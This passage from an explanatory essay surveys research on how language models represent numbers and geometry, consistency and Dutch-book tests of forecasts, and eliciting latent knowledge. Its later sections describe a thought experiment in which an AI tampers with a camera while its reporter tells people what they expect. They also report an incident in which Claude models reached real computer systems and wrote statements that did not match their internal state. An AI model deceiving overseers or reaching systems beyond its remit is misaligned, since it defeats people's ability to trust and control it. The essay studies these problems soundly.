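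The transformer learned last digits from several sources. When the researchers moved numbers into unrelated passages, the probe's accuracy fell to about 36 per cent, so the surrounding words had helped. Other numbers in the same passage also helped. But probes could barely recover a number's remainder when divided by 3, 7 or 9, even though divisibility by 3 is as basic in mathematics as divisibility by 5. These coordinates fit base-ten notation better than they fit the numbers themselves. When the researchers trained networks on addition in base 15 instead, the patterns had periods 3, 5 and 15.

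That result concerns only the coordinates a number starts with, and later layers may compute more. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, examined later layers in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B during addition and multiplication. For each quantity, such as a carry or an answer digit, they tested whether a probe could find it, whether its values formed a definite shape, whether that shape belonged to the quantity itself, and whether changing the shape changed the output.

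A shape may be borrowed from a related quantity. In 23 × 17 = 391, for example, the last digit depends only on 3 × 7 = 21, so a probe for the last digit may be detecting 21 instead. The shape appeared to be borrowed in 81 per cent of the 1,330 cases that reached this stage. Only 46 cases passed all four tests. Removing the directions that a shape occupied lowered accuracy by an average of 7.7 percentage points, compared with 12.6 for removing everything the probe had found.

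Those 46 cases make the networks' arithmetic look more illusory than it is. A last digit is derived from other quantities, so a "borrowed" shape is to be expected, and borrowed shapes affected the output about as often as the others. The 46 also include the same quantity several times, at different layers and with the data prepared in different ways. The more modest conclusion for world models is that a successful probe for a carry doesn't establish that the network keeps a separate record of it. Kumar and colleagues also refined the earlier account by finding that the best-fitting shape was usually a helix whose radius changes with the value.

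### Why long sums go wrong

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied harder sums, in which Qwen3-4B added three ten-digit numbers. The network writes its answer from left to right, so it has to judge what will carry over from the right before it has written those digits. The researchers propose that it estimates the carry as a continuous quantity:

Φ = *r*₁/10 + *r*₂/100 + *r*₃/1000 + …

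Here *r*₁ is the total of the column immediately to the right, *r*₂ the total of the next one, and so on. The true carry is Φ rounded down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the ones column to 11, so Φ for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. The hundreds digit is therefore 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6, and the answer is 651.

If the estimate is slightly noisy, mistakes should cluster where Φ is close to a whole number. Columns that total 9 and 9 give 0.99 and no carry, while columns that total 9 and 10 give exactly 1 and a carry of 1. The researchers' formula for the chance of an error is:

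P(error) = *Q*(δ/σ) + *Q*((1 − δ)/σ)

δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point, σ is the size of the noise, and *Q*(*x*) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds *x*. The best fit to the network's mistakes gave σ ≈ 0.05. At that level the formula predicts almost no errors when δ is 0.5, about 2 per cent at 0.1, and about 34 per cent at 0.02. Real errors followed this pattern fairly well, with an R² of 0.80.

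On this account, the network applies one rule throughout, and wrong digits come from misjudging borderline cases. Wen and colleagues repaired some errors by using two probes, one for the column's own total and one for Φ, and changing the digit when it didn't fit them. This raised the share of correct digits from 86.3 to 89.6 per cent. In a related version of the repair, supplying the true carry raised the share to 96.0 per cent, while supplying the true column total raised it only to 90.5, so the carry is the larger source of error.

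They also pushed the network's final layer from a typical "4" towards a typical "5" and saw the output change. This is weak evidence about how the network adds, because such a push just before the output would probably change the digit however the network had computed it.

The table separates what each group tested by changing the network from what it inferred less directly.

| Study | What the researchers changed inside a network | What they inferred less directly |
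|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | Individual units and larger components | That most important units are rules of thumb |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | A number's activity, replaced with a point on the helix | The detailed steps, which they traced only in GPT-J |
| Feucht and colleagues | Totals, moved between tasks, and the 28 adding units | That many wrong months come from a correct total, wrongly converted |
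| Fu and colleagues | Nothing, though they varied the training | That some networks' coordinates separate numbers by last digit |
| Kumar and colleagues | The directions that a shape occupies | Which quantity a shape belongs to |
| Wen and colleagues | The final layer only | That the network estimates a continuous carry |

Mathematicians also know more about addition than how to add. They know, for instance, that the order of the two numbers does not change the result. In *Probing the Limits of Mathematical World Models in LLMs*, a 2025 workshop study, Kvinge, Coda and colleagues examined whether language models capture this kind of structure in binary operations, which take two inputs *a* and *b* and produce an output *c*. They looked at the geometry of the space the inputs come from, simple properties of the numbers, and the algebraic properties of the operation.

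The models stored a good deal of information, such as which numbers divide *a* and *b* in a product *a* × *b*, and sometimes reconstructed a patch of the two-dimensional plane. But these representations "tended to be local in nature and lack robustness". Kantamneni and Tegmark saw something similar in GPT-J, where the line that represents a number's size breaks sharply at 100, although the mathematical number line has no break there.

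### One triangle in three forms

Most of these networks are small, and researchers studied them answering questions without written working. Behavioural tests can cover more capable models. In *Measuring Representation Robustness in Large Language Models for Geometry*, Jawandhia, Sinha and colleagues (2026) took 158 problems based on Indian school textbooks and wrote each in three forms.

A question about the area of a right-angled triangle with shorter sides 5 and 12 can be posed in Euclidean, coordinate or vector form. The Euclidean form gives the two lengths, and the area is ½ × 5 × 12 = 30. The coordinate form could give the corners as (0, 0), (5, 0) and (0, 12). The vector form could give the two sides as **u** = (5, 0) and **v** = (0, 12), and the area would be half the magnitude of their cross product, ½ |5 × 12 − 0 × 0| = 30.

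The three forms must have the same answer because each follows from the others by definition. If a model answers 30, 30 and 32, we can tell that at least one answer is wrong without knowing the right one. This test works only when the forms are exactly equivalent. In conversation, two ways of asking a question usually differ in emphasis or tone, and a good reply may reflect that difference. "Is it safe?" and "Is it dangerous?" are about the same fact, but an anxious person might deserve a different answer to each.

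Jawandhia and colleagues gave all three forms to eleven models.

| Model | Euclidean | Coordinate | Vector | Right in all three | Same answer in all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 77% | 78% | 72% | 66.5% | 78.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 54% | 56% | 50% | 46.8% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 54% | 49% | 46.2% | 81.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60% | 53% | 46% | 40.1% | 63.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58% | 56% | 45% | 39.2% | 49.4% |
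| DeepSeek Chat | 45% | 44% | 35% | 26.6% | 42.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 37% | 31% | 32% | 17.8% | 26.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29% | 27% | 28% | 14.5% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 32% | 21% | 23% | 12.0% | 17.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 27% | 22% | 20% | 8.9% | 19.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 14% | 13% | 4.4% | 10.1% |

The numbers in the column for problems solved in all three forms are low in large part because of difficulty, since a model can't solve more problems in all three forms than it solves in its weakest one. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 73 problems in vector form and got 63 of those right in the other two forms as well. The last column measures consistency better. GPT-5.2 changed its answer between forms on about 18 per cent of problems, Claude Haiku on 37 per cent and Llama on 90 per cent.

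GPT-5.2 also got 61 problems wrong in all three forms, and on about 56 of them, more than a third of the test, it gave the same wrong answer each time. Careless slips would usually produce different wrong answers, so they can't explain most of these failures. Taken at face value, the model's answers to those 56 or so problems were consistent but incorrect.

The follow-up experiment gives reason to doubt the original scores. The researchers asked six of the models to rewrite each problem in Euclidean form before solving it. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on vector problems rose from 45 to 97 per cent, and the researchers concluded that capable models can solve the problems but are sensitive to how a problem is stated. Yet Claude Haiku's accuracy also rose, from 60 per cent to at least 94, on problems that were already in Euclidean form. Something else in the new procedure must have helped, perhaps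 the extra pass through each problem or the different instructions. The original instructions required a strict output format, and any answer that broke it counted as wrong. A faulty answer key is a less likely explanation, because Claude Haiku matched nearly all of the expected answers in the follow-up.

The smaller gap between forms is more believable. Vector problems were the hardest for most of the stronger models, and form still made a difference for eight of the eleven models after the researchers controlled for question length and number of symbols. But vector problems often take more steps to solve, so even a model with a perfectly consistent picture of a triangle could make more mistakes when it has to calculate a cross product. Jawandhia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate this explanation from the others. They also did not reword questions within a single form,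 which would have shown how often a model changes its answer even when the form stays the same.

### One picture, several pictures or repaired rules

A model that is good at mathematics might convert every form of a problem into one internal picture and work on that. The best evidence that networks can do this is that Llama 3.1 8B uses the same mechanism for addition with months, weekdays and hours, at least for small sums.

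A model that is good at mathematics might hold several partial pictures of it and convert reliably between them. Mathematicians work like this much of the time. A geometer may draw a triangle for one step and write coordinates for the next, and the results are consistent because the rules for converting between the two are exact. Claude's separate routes for the rough size and last digit of a sum are a small example, and so are the local patches that Kvinge and colleagues found. Someone who sees only the answers can't distinguish such a model from one with a single picture, unless a conversion fails.

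A third possibility is that the model has mostly local rules, which often conflict, and that it corrects the resulting errors through long written reasoning. It tries a formula, then revises it when the result contradicts an earlier step. Claude's notes from the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contain corrections of this kind. Such a model's written work would be consistent even though its internal rules were not, and it would do much worse if it had to answer immediately.

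For small sums, the evidence favours a shared mechanism with some noise over a set of unrelated rules. This evidence doesn't cover geometry or algebra, and none of these researchers examined the internals of the models that wrote the proofs of 2026. Three experiments on the strongest models would help distinguish these possibilities.

| Experiment | One picture | Several pictures | Repaired local rules |
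|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the answer without any written working | Answers still agree across forms | Answers disagree mainly between particular pairs of forms | Agreement falls sharply |
| Copy the internal activity for a length from one form into another | The answer changes to fit the new length | The answer changes only after the network has converted the problem | Little or no effect |
| Teach the model an invented rule in one form only | It applies the rule in every form | It applies the rule where it converts well | It applies the rule only if it writes out the conversion |

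The problems would have to be easy enough for the model to solve in every form without writing out its working, or its answers would agree less often just because the questions were too hard. Each form would also need several wordings, to measure how much answers vary when the form stays the same.

Users can ask a model for an answer without written working if the developer lets them switch its reasoning off. Copying internal activity requires the model's parameters, which the companies with the strongest models mostly don't release. Reading the written reasoning is no substitute, because Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 bore little resemblance to what the network had done. Tracing the computation behind that reasoning would be slow even for the developers. In 2025, Anthropic needed a few hours of human work to understand what its method revealed about a prompt of a few dozen words,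 and a model may write thousands of words on one hard problem.

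## Can consistency be judged where there is no rulebook?

A triangle has one area, even if the person marking the answers doesn't know it. But people ask language models many questions whose answers nobody can look up, such as whether a firm will survive the next ten years or whether a suspect should get bail. No checker discards bad answers to these questions, so a model's contradictions reach the person who asked.

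This is a reason to think that consistency matters most where answers can't be checked. A mathematician who can check a proof in Lean doesn't need to care whether the model contradicted itself while producing it. Someone deciding whether to trust a forecast for 2035 can't wait for the outcome, and a contradiction is one of the few warning signs available now. A good record on past events is also evidence, but Paleka et al. (2026) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that information about the outcomes can leak into such tests in many ways, and that good scores may not carry over to real forecasting.

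Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned the argument into a method. Let *f* be the model and *x*₁, *x*₂, … some related questions. If a relation *P* holds between the questions, then a relation *Q* must hold between the true answers, even if nobody knows them. A consistent model satisfies:

*P*(*x*₁, *x*₂, …) ⟹ *Q*(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂), …)

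A football team must survive the group stage to win the World Cup, so a model that gives a team a 50 per cent chance of winning the Cup must give it at least a 50 per cent chance of surviving the group stage. If it gives 40 per cent for the group stage, at least one of the two numbers is wrong, though nobody can tell which.

Bail decisions show that the method needs little agreement. People disagree about who should get bail, but hardly anyone thinks an extra crime should improve a suspect's chances. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 suspects and altered versions of each. In 78 cases, the model refused bail on the original record and granted it on a worse one.

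Chess has a complete rulebook, but the rules don't settle who is winning. Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any person, scores positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Fluri and colleagues rotated and mirrored 200,000 boards without pawns, which should leave the score unchanged. Leela's score changed by more than 0.25 on 0.6 per cent of them. Letting it search eight times as much before scoring cut the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. So a system can be superb at a task and still sometimes contradict itself.

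### The same question in different words

The simplest relation between two questions is that they mean the same thing. Kunievsky and Evans (2025) use this relation to define a world model in *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs*. By their definition, a language model has a world model if it gives the same distribution of answers to every wording of a request and a different distribution when the user's purpose changes. Vafa and colleagues set the same conditions for the walker on a line, with the walker's position in place of the user's purpose.

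To measure this, the researchers took the number *v* in each reply and split its variance into three shares:

purpose = Var(E[*v* | purpose]) / Var(*v*)

wording = E[Var(E[*v* | wording] | purpose)] / Var(*v*)

instability = E[Var(*v* | wording)] / Var(*v*)

The shares add up to 1. Suppose a model is asked how many trucks a move will need, and its answers average 1 for a small load and 5 for a large one. The variance between purposes is then 4. Rewording the question shifts the average by half a truck either way, which adds 0.25, and repeated replies to the same wording have a variance of 1. Purpose accounts for 76 per cent of the total of 5.25, wording for 5 per cent and instability for 19 per cent.

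Kunievsky and Evans used 15 everyday questions about health, logistics, money, social plans and travel. They had GPT-4o-mini translate each question through two other languages and back into English, and kept the 50 most varied versions. They gave the key quantity in each version, such as the number of boxes, three different values and collected 50 replies for each value, so each model gave 7,500 answers per question. They tested five open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

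Instability had the largest share for every model, which is unsurprising because the questions left room for different assumptions about things like traffic. Larger models generally responded more to the purpose, but also slightly more to the wording. When the researchers left instability out, purpose had a larger share in the 70-billion-parameter model than in the other models for every subject except personal finance, though often by a modest margin.

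Rewording one of their questions, about trucks, accounted for only about 0.4 per cent of the variance in Llama 3.1 8B's answers. But the answers also hardly changed when the number of boxes rose from 150 to 1,000. Rewording had little effect because the model treated nearly all questions alike, as does the program that picks Connect-4 columns at random.

The shares also depend on things other than the model. Asking about 10,000 boxes instead of 1,000 would probably raise the purpose share of any model that can count, so the finding that models did better on health than on travel may partly reflect the values the researchers chose. An erratic model gets a low wording share because instability takes up most of the total. Unlike the three forms of the geometry problems, the rewordings were equivalent only in GPT-4o-mini's judgement.

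### Mistakes that repeat

A model could pass a rewording test by memorising one answer per question. To find out whether its answers come from a single world model, researchers need questions that use the same information in different ways. The wrong answers are the most useful, because they have no reason to agree with each other unless they have a common source. Correct answers would agree anyway, since they describe the same world.

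Suppose a model places a town 100 kilometres too far east. It should then underestimate the distance to a city further east and overestimate the distance to one further west. If the town is halfway between the equator and the pole, the model should also put sunrise there about five minutes too early. A model that makes only one of these mistakes is probably not using one map for all three answers.

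*World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) found that GPT-4o made the same mistakes however the prompt was phrased, and even in different languages. But substantially different prompts that relied on the same information often led to inconsistent results. Wolfram and Schein suggest that GPT-4o may not have a single world model behind all its answers.

So a model can pass a rewording test in several languages and still contradict itself when the task changes, much as models with potemkin understanding define a concept correctly and then misuse it. But contradictions between tasks don't prove that the model stores several maps. Different tasks need different calculations, and a model could start from the same mistaken map each time and add new errors in each calculation. GPT-4o is also an old model.

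### Bets that lose whatever happens

Forecasts allow a stricter test because probabilities must follow the rules of arithmetic. Suppose a forecaster will pay 0.60 for a bet that pays 1 if event A happens, and 0.50 for a bet that pays 1 if A does not happen. A trader who sells the forecaster both bets collects 1.10 and pays back 1, since exactly one bet will win. The forecaster loses 0.10 whatever happens. Such a set of bets is traditionally called a Dutch book.

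Rewording can lead to a Dutch book too. If a model gives an event a probability of 0.6 under one description and 0.5 under another, a trader can buy a bet on the event from the model at 0.5 and sell it back at 0.6. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats this as a test of whether a model assigns probabilities to events or only to descriptions of them.

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that looking for Dutch books is a complete test of consistency. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, explains the theorem: a finite set of stated probabilities avoids every sure loss if and only if some single probability distribution could have produced them all. Nobody needs to know which events actually happen. The size of the best Dutch book then measures how inconsistent the forecaster is:

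*L*(*p*) = max_b min_ω Σᵢ *b*ᵢ (**1**ᵢ(ω) − *p*ᵢ), with Σᵢ |*b*ᵢ| ≤ 1

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability stated for event *i*, and *b*ᵢ is the trader's stake on it, which is negative if the trader sells the bet. **1**ᵢ(ω) is 1 if the event happens in outcome ω and 0 otherwise. Without the limit on total stakes, a trader could increase any sure profit by betting more. In the example, the trader sells half a unit of each bet and makes 0.05. The nearest consistent forecast is 0.55 for A and 0.45 for not-A, each 0.05 away from the stated probability. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, prove that the largest sure profit always equals the distance to the nearest consistent forecast.

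### How consistent are the forecasts?

Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on four constraints. Forecasts for an event and its opposite should add up to 1, paraphrases should get the same answer, and forecasts of the 100-metre world record should never get slower in later years. The last constraint was Bayes' rule, P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A). The table shows how often a violation exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the last column, the researchers instructed GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together.

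| Constraint | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4, answering the opposite question too |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Paraphrases | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Quantities that can only rise or only fall | 42.0% | 16.0% | not tested |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The figures for Bayes' rule look worse than they are, because the researchers took the square root of the gap, so a gap of only 0.04 reached the threshold. The last column is more worrying, because the instructions removed most of the contradictions they targeted but none of the others, and the results for paraphrases got slightly worse.

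Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, found the same problem with ten constraints and newer models. They built a program that asked a model several related questions and adjusted its forecasts to remove the trader's profit. This made the forecasts more consistent on the constraint it used, but did not reliably make them more consistent on the others or more accurate.

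A forecaster that answers 50 per cent to everything can pass some consistency checks without any knowledge of the events, because it never contradicts itself on paraphrases or on an event and its opposite. It fails the constraint on conditional probabilities, P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B), because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25 and it would answer 0.5. Violations of that constraint were also a good guide to accuracy. Their correlation with forecasting error across models was 0.92 on questions from prediction sites and 0.71 on questions based on news articles. For an event and its opposite, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. There were few models to compare, and Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and better at forecasting.

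Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They showed each model 60 days of returns on a stock and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in various ranges. They asked about 14 such events in each of 100 cases, with a separate session for every question. The trader's guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores (the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome) between 0.197 and 0.216. But the models ranked in nearly the same order on both measures, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

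GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five runs for 95 per cent of the questions, so randomness explains little of its inconsistency. Irrelevant remarks mattered more, and the model became much less consistent when the user mentioned feeling optimistic or having a gut feeling that the probability was about 70 per cent. It was also less consistent on questions that linked two stocks or several days.

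When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events in one query, the trader's profit fell almost to zero. The model can produce consistent numbers when it sees every question at once, because it can adjust them to add up. But people who ask one question at a time need the numbers it gives in separate answers to be compatible.

Some evidence suggests that accuracy leads to consistency more readily than the reverse. Andrews notes that when Chandak and colleagues trained a model in 2025 on how events turned out, it contradicted itself less often, although the training did not target contradictions. But all the correlations between consistency and accuracy come from questions whose answers eventually became known. Nobody can check whether they also hold for questions that are never answered, which is a problem for anyone who relies on consistency to judge those answers.

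### The human simulator

Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 per cent is consistent, and no trader can build a Dutch book against the forecaster. People would soon notice that mistake. A harder case is a model whose answers agree with each other and with everything people can observe, but whose internal picture contradicts them.

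*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes such a case in a thought experiment. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery, choosing its actions by predicting what the camera will show afterwards. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might tamper with the camera so that it shows a diamond that is no longer there. To predict that picture, the system has to represent the tampering somewhere in its internal activity.

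The owners therefore add a reporter, a part of the network that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer. One possible reporter, the direct translator, translates the system's own representation of the world into human terms. If the system represents what occupies each point in space, the translator searches those points for the diamond. Another, the human simulator, predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video and the list of actions, and gives that as its answer.

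People judge the simple cases correctly, so the two reporters give the same answers and get the same marks in training. They differ only after tampering that people can't detect, when the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes".

The human simulator could pass every test described so far. Rewording a question doesn't change what a viewer would believe, so the answer stays the same. Its answers about the pedestal, the thief and the value of the vault's contents would all be consistent with the diamond being in place. Christiano and colleagues assume for simplicity that the simulated person reasons by the laws of probability, which also rules out a Dutch book. Real people break those laws, so a faithful simulator of real people would fail some tests. But its contradictions would be ordinary human ones, and nobody could learn anything about the camera from them.

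*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training method that gives feedback only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. In one example, a system answers questions about the weather from measurements such as temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers have no measurements of sunshine, so they can't check its answers about sunshine. A system that reports its own best guess and one that predicts what the developers would accept may then do equally well in training. The theorem rules out only a guarantee, so training might still usually produce an honest system. It also doesn't cover methods that inspect the network's internal activity.

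In a recent case, a model's statements may have been a poor guide to its internal state, though nobody has shown that a current model is a human simulator. In 2026, Anthropic investigated incidents in which Claude models reached real computer systems during what they had been told were simulated security exercises. Pierucci and colleagues recount that Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite substantial evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic later warned against inferring what the model believed from its written reasoning alone. It had examined the model's internal activity and found weak evidence that some of the written statements were more confident than the model's internal state, or did not match it.

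Consistency can also guide a search inside a network. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier method, by Burns and colleagues, that looks for latent knowledge using only simple logical constraints. It also reports that a newer method, which uses no human labels, matched or exceeded human supervision on various tasks. That is encouraging, but a network's record of what people believe could satisfy the same logical constraints as its record of what is true, so those constraints alone can't distinguish the two.

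### Where a probe's labels come from

A related difficulty is that probes need labelled examples. In Othello, a short program can apply the rules to any list of moves and label the colour of every square. No program can apply rules in this way to decide which sentences are polite, harmful or deceptive, so people have to label them. A probe can therefore find only distinctions that somebody has already drawn.

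Pierucci and colleagues describe the same dependence in other methods. Some researchers compare a network's units with a fixed list of visual concepts. Others start from a description of a character trait and look for the matching direction in the network's activity. Some methods divide the activity into features without any labels, but researchers commonly judge them by whether people can name the features. Language models may therefore look familiar inside partly because researchers search for familiar things. The models may also really contain mostly human categories, because they learned from human writing. Present methods can't easily separate these two explanations.

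The researchers propose a field called xeno-interpretability to look for what the usual methods miss. It would study xeno-representations, which are distinctions that a model represents and uses but for which people have no adequate concept. In an imaginary example, the same signal responds to a deceptive promise in a dialogue, a deceptive cadence in music and an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule. People might call all of these broken expectations, but the network groups them by a more exact distinction.

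### More properties than descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues support the proposal with an argument about the sizes of infinite sets. They count any set of a network's possible internal states as a property. For example, all the states in which the signal for refusing a request is strong form one such set. If the network's activity can take any value on a continuous scale, it has infinitely many possible states, and Cantor's theorem implies that no numbered list could include every set of them. But a numbered list could include every finite description, since a description is a string of symbols. Some properties must therefore have no finite description in any language or code.

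The mathematics is correct, but we learn little about language models from it. The same argument applies to a mercury thermometer, which nobody thinks has alien concepts, if the mercury can stand at any height.

A real network also has limited numerical precision, so it has a finite number of states, *N*, and 2ᴺ properties. A long enough list could describe any of them. Pierucci and colleagues accept this but argue that the descriptions may be far too long to be practical. The same is true of very simple objects. Thirteen on-off switches have 8,192 settings and therefore about 10²⁴⁶⁶ properties. An alphabet of 100 symbols allows only 10²⁰⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 characters, so nearly all of these properties are too complicated to describe in a text of that length.

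Almost all of these properties are arbitrary collections of states that have no effect on anything. Under the paper's much narrower definition, a network represents a distinction only if its activity reliably tracks some regularity and contributes to what the network computes. Counting sets can't show how many such representations exist or how many lack a human counterpart. Pierucci and colleagues leave both questions to experiment, and so far all their examples of xeno-representations are hypothetical.

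### Locating without interpreting

The more useful part of the proposal separates locating a representation from interpreting it. Researchers can find a pattern of activity that recurs across many texts, measure when it is strong, and change it to see how the output changes. They can compare the effect with that of random changes of the same size, and repeat the experiment on new texts. They can do all this without naming what the pattern represents. On this approach, a pattern is a candidate xeno-representation if it is stable and affects the output, but no attempt to describe it in human terms works well.

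It is hard to see how anyone could confirm a candidate, though. Someone could have found the circles that language models use for addition, and changed the models' answers by altering them, before realising what the circles represented. Researchers may be unable to interpret a pattern simply because nobody has thought of the right concept yet.

Even so, this approach might help with the diamond. Suppose researchers find a signal in the system that guards the vault and change it while keeping the predicted video and the list of actions the same. A human simulator's answer about the diamond can't change, because it depends only on the video and the actions. A direct translator's answer should change if the signal carries information about where the diamond is. But a direct translator would also ignore a signal about the vault's temperature, so an unchanged answer is suspicious only if someone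 has worked out what the signal means.
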